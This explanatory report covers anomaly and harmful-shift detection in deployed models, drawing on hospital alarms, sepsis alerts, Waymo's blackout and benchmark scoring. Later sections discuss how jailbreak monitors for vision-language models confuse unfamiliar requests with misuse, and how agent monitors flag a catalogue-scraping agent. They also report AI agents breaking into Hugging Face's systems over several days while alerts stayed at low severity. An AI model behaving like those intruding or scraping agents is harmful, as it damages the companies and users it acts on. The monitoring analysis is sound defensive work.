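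Suppose a filter made errors on 10 per cent of 10,000 held-back messages, and the operator tolerates 5 points more. A standard bound puts $R_0$ below 11.4 per cent, so the lower bound on the running average has to pass 16.4 per cent. One simple confidence sequence subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(t(t+1)/0.025\right)}{2t}}$$

from the average error after $t$ messages. If the error rate is 30 per cent from the first day, the alarm comes after about 430 labelled messages. If it is 20 per cent, the alarm takes about 8,200. Tighter bounds exist and shorten both delays.

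The running average also reacts slowly to late changes. If the filter works normally for 10,000 messages before its error rate jumps to 30 per cent, the same calculation needs another 8,000 messages to detect the jump, because the earlier good results dilute the bad ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a remedy that compares two confidence sequences, one running forwards from the start and the other backwards from the latest observation. The method signals a change when the two stop overlapping. The expected delay is shorter for larger rises in risk.

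Labels are often expensive, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions to help monitor risk. Prediction-powered statistics generally estimates a quantity from plentiful model predictions, then corrects the estimate with a small labelled sample. For example, a second model might estimate that the filter is wrong on 12 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled messages. If it also estimates 12 per cent on 200 labelled messages, but the filter is actually wrong on 20 per cent of those, the estimate for the whole stream is raised by 8 percentage points to 20 per cent. This correction prevents a lasting bias when the second model is wrong, and the operator needs fewer labels for the same precision when the second model is good.

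### Late labels and changing frequencies

A classifier's error rate can rise even when the classifier hasn't become worse at its task. The table shows two changes to the pneumonia example, an outbreak and a new form of the disease that the classifier often misses. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

| | Patients with pneumonia | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
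| Before | 5% | 80% | 95% | 94.3% | 46% |
| Outbreak | 20% | 80% | 95% | 92.0% | 80% |
| New form | 5% | 60% | 95% | 93.3% | 39% |

Accuracy falls more in the outbreak, even though the classifier still recognises both ill and healthy patients as well as before. An alarm based on accuracy is therefore likely to go off sooner for the outbreak than for the new form.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose monitoring recall and specificity separately. In medical diagnosis, for example, neither depends on how common the disease is, as long as ill and healthy patients each go on looking the same. On artificial streams and four real datasets, detectors based on the error rate raised excess false alarms under label shift, but their detector did not.

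They also divide a change in a performance measure among its possible causes by multiplying the change in each underlying quantity by that quantity's effect on the measure. With recall $r$ and specificity $s$, accuracy is $\pi r + (1 - \pi)s$. A small rise in $\pi$ changes accuracy by $r - s$ (here −0.15) times that rise, so the outbreak, which raises $\pi$ by 15 points, lowers accuracy by 2.25 points. A change in recall is multiplied by $\pi$, or 0.05, so the 20-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by one point. The division is only approximate when several quantities change a lot at once. It also worked less well as an alarm, since the version of the detector based on it did raise excess false alarms under label shift.

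Whether the outbreak counts as harmful depends on what the operator can do about it. It could be harmful by Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition, because the classifier now makes more errors per patient. But retraining the classifier to recognise pneumonia better would be the wrong response to a change in how common pneumonia is. A hospital might instead adjust the probability at which the classifier flags a patient.

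Both calculations need labels, which may arrive weeks later. Until then, Prati and de Faria count each case using the classifier's own probabilities. A flagged patient with a 70 per cent probability of pneumonia counts as 0.7 of a correct detection and 0.3 of a false alarm. The error in this estimate depends on how far the probabilities are from the true frequencies, which is a serious weakness when the relation between images and disease changes. If the classifier gives patients with the new form a 2 per cent probability of pneumonia, the estimate counts them almost entirely as healthy, so recall appears normal until the diagnoses arrive. In the experiments, the correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

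Some labels never arrive. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have, so the model's decisions determine which of its errors are visible. Rare outcomes can also leave recall undefined. If 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, about 8 per cent of windows with 50 patients contain no cases, and recall is zero divided by zero. Software often reports this as 0 or 1, which looks like a sudden change in performance. Prati and de Faria report no value for these windows.

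### Estimating harm without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) extend risk tracking to streams with no new labels. They train a second model, the error estimator, on old labelled data to predict where the deployed model goes wrong, and use its predictions in place of the true errors. They aim to detect any shift that makes the errors worse, whether it began in the inputs or in the outcome frequencies.

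Suppose a spam filter makes errors on 5 per cent of English messages and 30 per cent of messages in other languages. If the share of other languages rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a good estimate of the overall error rises from 7.5 to 17.5 per cent, which could justify an alarm. If the share of English messages rises instead, the estimate falls and there is no alarm, although the inputs have changed. For the link-based filter, however, an estimator fitted to March data would put the error at 10 per cent with or without a link, and would still give 10 per cent in May, when the true figure is 66.

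A different approach measures how firmly the training data determine the answers on new inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan's *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which trains a small group of extra classifiers to agree with the deployed classifier on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on a new batch. These aims conflict when the new batch resembles the familiar data, which makes disagreement hard. Detectron raises an alarm if the extra classifiers disagree far more than they could on a normal batch. The alarm indicates only a risk of errors, because the deployed classifier may still be right about the new batch.

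### CALD and its 14 datasets

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are neural networks for tables of data, pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies labelled rows along with new ones, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without training on the user's data. Detectron is impractical here because it would need a separately trained copy of the network.

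Their monitor, CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), makes a brief temporary change to the network's last layers, the decoder:

1. Set aside some labelled normal rows as an anchor.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled rows and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Adjust the decoder for 50 small steps, so that it stays correct on the anchor but contradicts its recorded predictions on the batch.
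4. Record the remaining error on the anchor, then restore the original decoder.
5. Repeat this for 50 normal batches. Raise an alarm on a new batch if its anchor error is below the 5th percentile of the normal ones.

An unusually low anchor error is the warning sign. The network makes confident predictions on familiar rows, and forcing it to contradict them damages the parts of it used for the anchor. With two categories, the penalty for failing to contradict a prediction is $-\ln(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the original answer. The penalty is 4.6 when $p$ is 99 per cent and only 0.9 when $p$ is 60 per cent. The network is usually less certain on unfamiliar rows, so contradicting its predictions there interferes less with the anchor.

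With fixed settings and interchangeable normal batches, the false alarm rate is at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the anchor error is lower on average under sufficiently extreme shifts. The proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, so the evidence for CALD on realistic shifts comes from experiments.

They tested CALD with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. These included tables of bank customers and hospital patients, and images and texts that other networks had converted into numbers. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows their average results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. MSP is the maximum softmax probability from the previous section, and GradOrth is a score based on the network's gradients.

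| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts, without Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 50% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 38% |
| MSP | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% | 61% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86% | 14% | 17% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD best balances the two kinds of error. The averages support this for TabICL, but CALD and plain MSP are about equal when one dataset is excluded. On that dataset, Adult, a table of personal incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD correctly raised no alarm, while MSP raised one on every batch. CALD also relies on the network being less certain on unfamiliar rows, so it may partly measure the same thing as MSP.

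The results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the step size for each dataset was chosen with knowledge of the shifted data. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover that procedure. According to the paper, a fixed step size gave similar average detection.

CALD often raised alarms on harmless shifts. On records of diabetes patients, it raised an alarm on at least 92 per cent of batches with either network, even though accuracy had improved by 2.3 points. On bank marketing data, it raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of batches. Accuracy there had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for a harmful shift, so some operators would have wanted the alarm.

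Nguyen and colleagues separated novelty from harm more clearly in an experiment with artificial data. They moved the inputs along the boundary between two categories, which made them unfamiliar but no harder to classify. CALD hardly reacted to a shift of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1.

They explain that this is unavoidable for a monitor of this kind, because accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, while the anchor error can change when inputs move anywhere. Telling harmful movement from harmless movement requires knowing where the mistakes are, which takes labels or an assumption that the old mistakes are still a good guide. CALD also isn't designed for pure label shift or for changes in the relation between inputs and answers, so it offers no protection against a collapse like the spam filter's in May.

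### Evidence from hospitals

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested whether drift alarms track a classifier's performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 emerged. The classifier predicted 14 findings from each image, and its predictions could be compared with the radiologists' reports.

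The study found that performance was a poor proxy for drift, and that detecting drift depended on the sample size. Because the goal was to detect drift, the study treated this as a reason not to rely on performance alone. For an operator who wants to know about harm, the same result means a drift alarm is weak evidence that the classifier has got worse.

Steady overall performance doesn't rule out harm either, because a classifier could become much worse at detecting one disease while its average performance barely changed. If the operator monitors the average AUROC over 14 findings, a fall of 0.14 on one of them lowers the average by only 0.01. A useful comparison would therefore check drift alarms against performance on each finding and in each group of patients.

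*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, distinguishes the three properties in its title. A new scanner might add a faint border to every image, which a monitor can detect but which is irrelevant to diagnosis. A change in the patients' age is relevant to diagnosis, but the classifier may handle it well. A change is harmful only if it makes the classifier's answers worse. The study examines what an operator should conclude, and what action is justified, when monitors of the images and monitors of the outputs disagree.

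*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) connects detecting a shift to repairing the clinical model. Repair is another way to test an alarm's value, because an alarm is more useful if acting on it improves the predictions than if it merely coincides with a change in the data.

### A misuse monitor and harmless medical images

A monitor can also mistake novelty for bad intent. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and some users try to make them ignore their safety rules. JailDAM, a monitor for these attempts, uses an autoencoder trained only on ordinary requests and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of misuse. This should in principle catch new kinds of misuse, because the monitor doesn't depend on examples of old ones.

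*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested the monitor on harmless questions about medical images, a subject missing from its training data.

| Requests | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, of the kind used in training | 0.099 |
| Harmful | 0.158 |
| Harmless medical | 0.166 |

The harmless medical requests scored slightly higher on average than the harmful ones, so raising the threshold can't separate them. When the researchers added the medical requests and some harmless text-only instructions to the test, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71 and precision fell from 95 to 57 per cent. Precision fell partly because the second test had more harmless requests. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many there are, so its fall is better evidence that the monitor confuses unfamiliar requests with harmful ones.

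The proposed remedy is contrastive scoring, which uses examples of both kinds:

$$\text{score} = \text{distance to harmless examples} - \text{distance to harmful examples}$$

Suppose a medical question and a harmful request are both at distance 8 from the nearest harmless examples. A monitor trained only on ordinary requests gives them the same score. The medical question is at distance 12 from the harmful examples and the harmful request is at distance 3, so their contrastive scores are −4 and 5. The contrastive score resembles the likelihood ratio described earlier, which also needs a model of the anomalies.

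In a harder test with several sources of data, adding a second autoencoder trained on harmful requests raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. This mostly improved detection of misuse, which rose from 71 to 93 per cent. False alarms, the problem the second autoencoder was meant to fix, fell only from 27 to 24 per cent. Contrastive scores from the protected model's own activations did better, with average false alarm rates between 10 and 25 per cent, depending on the model and layer. Even 10 per cent would be a lot for a service whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

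Contrastive scoring also protects somewhat less against unknown misuse. The new detectors failed on one unfamiliar type of misuse, spread over several messages, until the researchers added examples of it to the training data. Five to ten examples were enough for a large improvement. This could help an operator who finds new misuse quickly, but the operator still needs another method to find the first examples.

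### What is normal for an AI agent?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, for example by searching files or calling other software. Their normal behaviour depends heavily on the task. An agent may open three files to summarise an invoice and 3,000 to audit a year's accounts. If the baseline is 20 files with a standard deviation of 10, the audit would have a standardised error of 298. An agent that opens 20 files, including the payroll, to summarise one invoice would have an error of zero.

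The web server's operator solved a similar problem by making the expectation depend on the hour. There are only 24 hours in a day, but an agent's next task may be one that nobody has given it before. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* says that a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how each action fits the assignment. Even identifying the agent can be hard. For example, the article cites a software company's security chief who describes AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine.

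The article reports a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a vendor that benefits commercially from demand for behavioural monitoring. Nearly half the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76 per cent for user sign-ins.

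Yet about 72 per cent of respondents considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, a group that includes agents, than from people. This may be because the group also includes accounts for routine jobs such as scheduled backups, which are easy to predict, or because respondents overestimate their own systems. The survey relies on self-assessment and the article gives no sample size, so it is evidence that security teams disagree, but weak evidence of how well agent baselines work.

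Google's Agent Anomaly Detection tries to take the task into account by having a language model read suspicious sessions. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The detector is often summarised as a statistical pass followed by a language model, but Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists three layers:

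1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the logs of all sessions and pick out unusual ones.
2. A language model examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. Where necessary, a closer analysis looks at individual uses of tools and the values the agent passed to them.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an agent that looks up a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the query from different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session produces no errors and breaks no explicit rule. The security system's statistical layer flags the session for its number of repeated calls, and its language model classifies the activity as systematic copying. The system reports a critical severity and a probability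 of 95 per cent.

The verdict is plausible, but an employee doing an annual stocktake could produce the same sequence of calls. The language model can distinguish the two cases only if the session shows what the user wanted and whether the user was allowed to access the whole catalogue. Google is working on letting customers write their own rules for what counts as an anomaly in their business, which would supply some of that information.

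The layered design can reduce false alarms more easily than missed detections. Suppose the statistical layer flags 5 per cent of normal sessions and 60 per cent of harmful ones, and the language model then clears 90 per cent of the flagged normal sessions and confirms 90 per cent of the flagged harmful ones. The false alarm rate falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, but the detection rate also falls, from 60 to 54 per cent. A better language model could raise the detection rate to at most 60 per cent, because it never reads the sessions that the statistical layer didn't flag. The session in which an agent opened the payroll among its 20 files could be one of these. These figures are hypothetical, because Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false alarm rates.

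The analysis runs outside the live session to avoid slowing the agent down. According to Help Net Security, an application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed its thresholds. But by then the agent may already have completed the action that caused the alarm.

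## What happens when alarms reach people

A good detector can still give a security team mostly false alarms, because harmful events are rare. Suppose a company's computers log a million events a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful events and raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. It produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

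Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to attacks on computer networks. The base rate is the share of events that are harmful, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the ratio of true to false alarms:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

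In the example, the first fraction is 1/99,999 and the second is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so the ratio is about 0.009. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Change | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catch every harmful event | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
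| Cut the false alarm rate to 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Monitor only the 50,000 riskiest events | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Perfect detection improves the ratio by only a ninth, while each tenfold cut in the false alarm rate improves it tenfold. Monitoring fewer events also helps, but the figure in the last row holds only if the 50,000 events include all ten harmful ones.

Axelsson's example was a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector catches every trace, its false alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate half the alarms being false. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system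 by that point.

The problem remains when harmful events are much more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of them. The model's AUROC was 0.86. At the chosen threshold, it caught 62 per cent of the sepsis cases but also raised an alert on 12.4 per cent of the other stays, which meant about six false alerts for every true one.

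### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

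Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8 per cent were false. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms they checked. The monitor missed some of this patient's heartbeats because the signal was weak in most leads, although it was strong enough in the chest lead. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms must have been false too. The figures cover only these six types, which made up about 0.5 per cent of all the alarms.

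Many of the true alarms didn't require action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines recommend drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. In 12 of them, the tachycardia lasted at least 30 seconds. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

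Alarm fatigue occurs when people hear so many alarms that they become less sensitive to them. Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Researchers know less about how the number of alarms affects the response. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), a systematic review, cites an estimate that responding to alarms takes 35 per cent of an intensive care nurse's working time. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that there is no good evidence on exactly how alarm load relates to fatigue, and no agreed way to measure fatigue.

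*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month didn't report significantly more fatigue than the others. But a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and days worked are only a rough measure of how many alarms a nurse hears. It is still reasonable to believe that too many alarms can make staff miss a real one, but the evidence doesn't show how many are too many.

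### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts after nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues examined whether the number of alerts had risen. They compared scores from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

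| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert that day | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. This is good evidence that the model produced more work for staff, as the nurses had said. It doesn't show that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues didn't check the alerts against diagnoses.

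Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. But the loss of healthier patients can't fully explain why the share of patients with alerts rose to 21 per cent. If the only change had been that 3,525 patients without alerts stayed away, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14 per cent of the remaining patients. More patients must also have had high scores, presumably including people with severe COVID-19.

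Wong and colleagues add that even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis. They also counted at most one alert per patient per day, so their total excludes repeats on the same day.

Pausing the alerts also stopped the true ones. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of death. Hospitals may have improved other parts of their sepsis care at the same time, so the alerts may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a system with many false alerts may be worth keeping if staff act on the true ones.

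### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

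The car's uncertainty about a particular junction triggered a request. Each request needed a person's attention, as an alarm does, although the trigger was not a statistical anomaly detector. The blackout made many cars send requests at once.

Waymo (2026) gave the following timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service:

- **Noon:** The first traffic lights were dark. For the first few hours, the cars crossed these junctions without notable problems.
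- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began to bring some cars back to its depot because its own buildings had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and remote staff took longer than usual to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.
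- **The next day:** The service resumed, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two cars that police, fire or other emergency staff moved by hand.

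Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published within days of the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. Waymo says that requests rose, but neither account gives the number of requests or the response times, so outsiders can't calculate how far the staff fell behind.

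Since then, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which amounts to a simple anomaly detector for the requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. The company is also refining the confirmation rules, which date from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so that cars cross dark junctions more decisively.

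Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. The loss of protection depends on how often staff used to tell a car to wait, a figure Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include.

### Why staffing for the average fails

False alarms from repeated tests on independent data arrive at a fairly steady rate, so a team can plan for them, but alarms with a common cause arrive together.

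Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of 800 cars makes 4 requests a minute on a normal day, and that remote staff can answer 6. If the requests are independent, they average 240 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a capacity of 360 an hour looks more than sufficient. If a blackout raises the rate to 10 a minute, the queue grows by 4 a minute. After an hour, 240 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 40 minutes to reach the front. If the rate then returns to normal, staff can reduce the queue by only 2 a minute, and need two more hours to clear it.

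Even a weak common cause matters when there are many sources. If each of $n$ cars makes a request in a given minute with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two cars is $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

For 800 independent cars and $p = 0.005$, the standard deviation of the workload is 2 requests a minute. A correlation of only 0.01 between cars raises it to 6, though nobody would notice so weak a link by comparing two cars.

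The company could hire enough staff to answer 10 requests a minute, but those staff would be busy only 40 per cent of the time on a normal day. Borrowing staff from elsewhere doesn't always work either. The pandemic raised sepsis alerts at many hospitals in the same weeks, so a hospital with too many alerts couldn't count on its neighbours for help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a smaller version of this problem, in which alarms from several patients sound together and a nurse has to decide whom to see first.

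### Detecting the Hugging Face intrusion

People can also respond late because a system records the right signals without alerting anyone. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were OpenAI models and the attack lasted from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The system discovered the intrusion by linking several signals. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT firm noze, summarises a longer report that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The summary names two sources of signals: a tool that analyses programs as they run and a system that collects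 security logs from across the network.

Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time of the first signal. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week", probably around Monday the 13th. According to noze, the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut network access. Their first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, so the delay between the first signal and the cut was less than four and a half days, and may have been much shorter.

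The accounts differ on how well the detection worked. Hugging Face says that linking signals exposed the intrusion, while noze writes that the signals weren't linked during the attack and that the system failed to raise the severity of the alerts. TryHackMe, a security training site, also attributes the lost response time to an alert that stayed at too low a severity and didn't page the on-call team. Hugging Face and noze could both be right if the system linked the signals only near the end of the attack, but that is an inference.

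Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that signals had waited over the weekend, although the company doesn't say so in its disclosure. About two thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts, so a weekend delay could have mattered a great deal. Faster paging would not have helped if the system had rated an alert too low, because it pages people only for high-severity signals.

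### Grouping related alarms

A system can reduce the load by merging alarms that have the same cause. One patient in the San Francisco study had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, when the hospital's default limit was 130. In six days the monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the heart rate, although the condition was continuous. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the fibrillation starts or stops. Similarly, marking a blackout region on Waymo's map can replace many separate questions about the region's junctions.

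Grouping alarms can hide a new problem that causes the same symptom as an old one. If the patient starts to bleed and the heart rate climbs to 150, the monitor may add the new alarms to a group that the nurse has already dismissed. Reopening the group when the rate rises clearly above its earlier range would help, but it would also bring back some false alarms.

Grouping can also turn weak signals into a strong one, as Hugging Face's system eventually did. Suppose three independent monitors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a normal day and a 60 per cent chance of an alarm during an intrusion.

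| Rule for calling a person | Chance on a normal day | Chance during an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor raises an alarm | 3.0% | 94% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 0.03% | 65% |

Requiring alarms from two of the three monitors cuts false calls a hundredfold, but it misses about a third of intrusions. The reduction in false calls is much smaller if the monitors aren't independent, for example because a routine software update sets off all three.

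### Ranking by consequence

It is better to rank alarms by expected cost than by how surprising they are. The expected cost is the probability of a real problem multiplied by what that problem would cost. An alarm with a 60 per cent chance of being a $1,000 fault has an expected cost of $600, while one with a 2 per cent chance of being a $500,000 theft has an expected cost of $10,000. The possible theft should be investigated first, even though that alarm is probably false.

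Someone has to estimate those costs, and a wrong estimate can add to the alarm load. The San Francisco monitors came with a silent text message for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a heart rhythm that doesn't require treatment, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning. It sounded 4,361 times in the month. Of these alarms, 94.8 per cent were false, and none was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The Hugging Face alerts, by contrast, may have been ranked too low.

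Staff can correct a ranking only if they study the false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms deserve the same analysis as true ones. For example, a monitor that used the chest lead could have avoided many of the false alarms for the patient with the weak heart signal.

### Limits on escalation

If a security team can investigate 50 alarms a day and the detector raises 1,009, of which 9 are true, 50 chosen at random will include a true one on fewer than half of days. A daily limit therefore needs a good ranking. It also shares a defect with a constant alarm rate, because on a day with many real attacks the team still sees only 50 alarms. Waymo's new surge alert partly addresses this by treating the excess as a reason to call someone.

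Another way to limit escalation is to wait and see whether the problem passes. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before they reported ventricular tachycardia, 156 of the 168 true alarms would not have sounded. The other 12, all life-threatening, would have sounded half a minute late. That is a serious drawback for this rhythm, but the same delay may be acceptable for less dangerous changes.

### When nobody answers

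Every system that asks for help needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. During the blackout, Waymo's cars waited, which is cautious for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at once can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. The default action therefore has to be safe even when the whole fleet takes it. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, which kept them out of traffic but ended the service for passengers.

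A detector could also block every suspicious event until someone has checked it. In the example at the start of this section, this would interrupt about 1,000 harmless events a day to stop 9 harmful ones, or about 111 for each harmful event. Blocking is worthwhile only if the average harmful event it stops would do more damage than 111 interruptions. That may be true for large bank transfers, but it is unlikely for ordinary web requests.

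Some default settings remove protection when a patient may need it. If electrical noise on a heart monitor continues for long enough, the San Francisco monitors suspend all detection of abnormal rhythms, including deadly ones. They sound a technical alarm when this happens, so the patient's safety depends on a nurse noticing it among the other alarms.

Automatic blocking can also hinder the people who respond to an attack. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and now advise other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

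## How detectors are tested, and what the tests hide

Operators who choose a detector usually rely on published tests. Researchers run each detector on recorded time series with labelled anomalies and then, as *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes, reduce the sequence of surprise scores to a single performance figure. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall:

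$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Scoring every point separately can understate a detector's usefulness. If a database fails for 100 minutes and the detector raises a single alarm in the first minute, the operator knows about the failure, but recall is only 1 per cent. Point adjustment, a scoring rule from 2018, counts the whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

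This rule gives far too much credit to guessing. Suppose a program flags 2 per cent of points at random. The chance that it hits a 100-point stretch at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$$

In a test with 10,000 points, including five anomalous stretches of 100 points each, the program's average results are as follows.

| | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
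| Without adjustment | 10 | 190 | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |
| With adjustment | 434 | 190 | 70% | 87% | 0.77 |

The adjustment multiplies the number of hits without changing the number of false alarms, so it inflates the score more when the anomalous stretches are longer. If the 500 anomalous points form a single stretch, flagging 1 per cent of points at random gives an F1 of about 0.91.

### Random scores against published detectors

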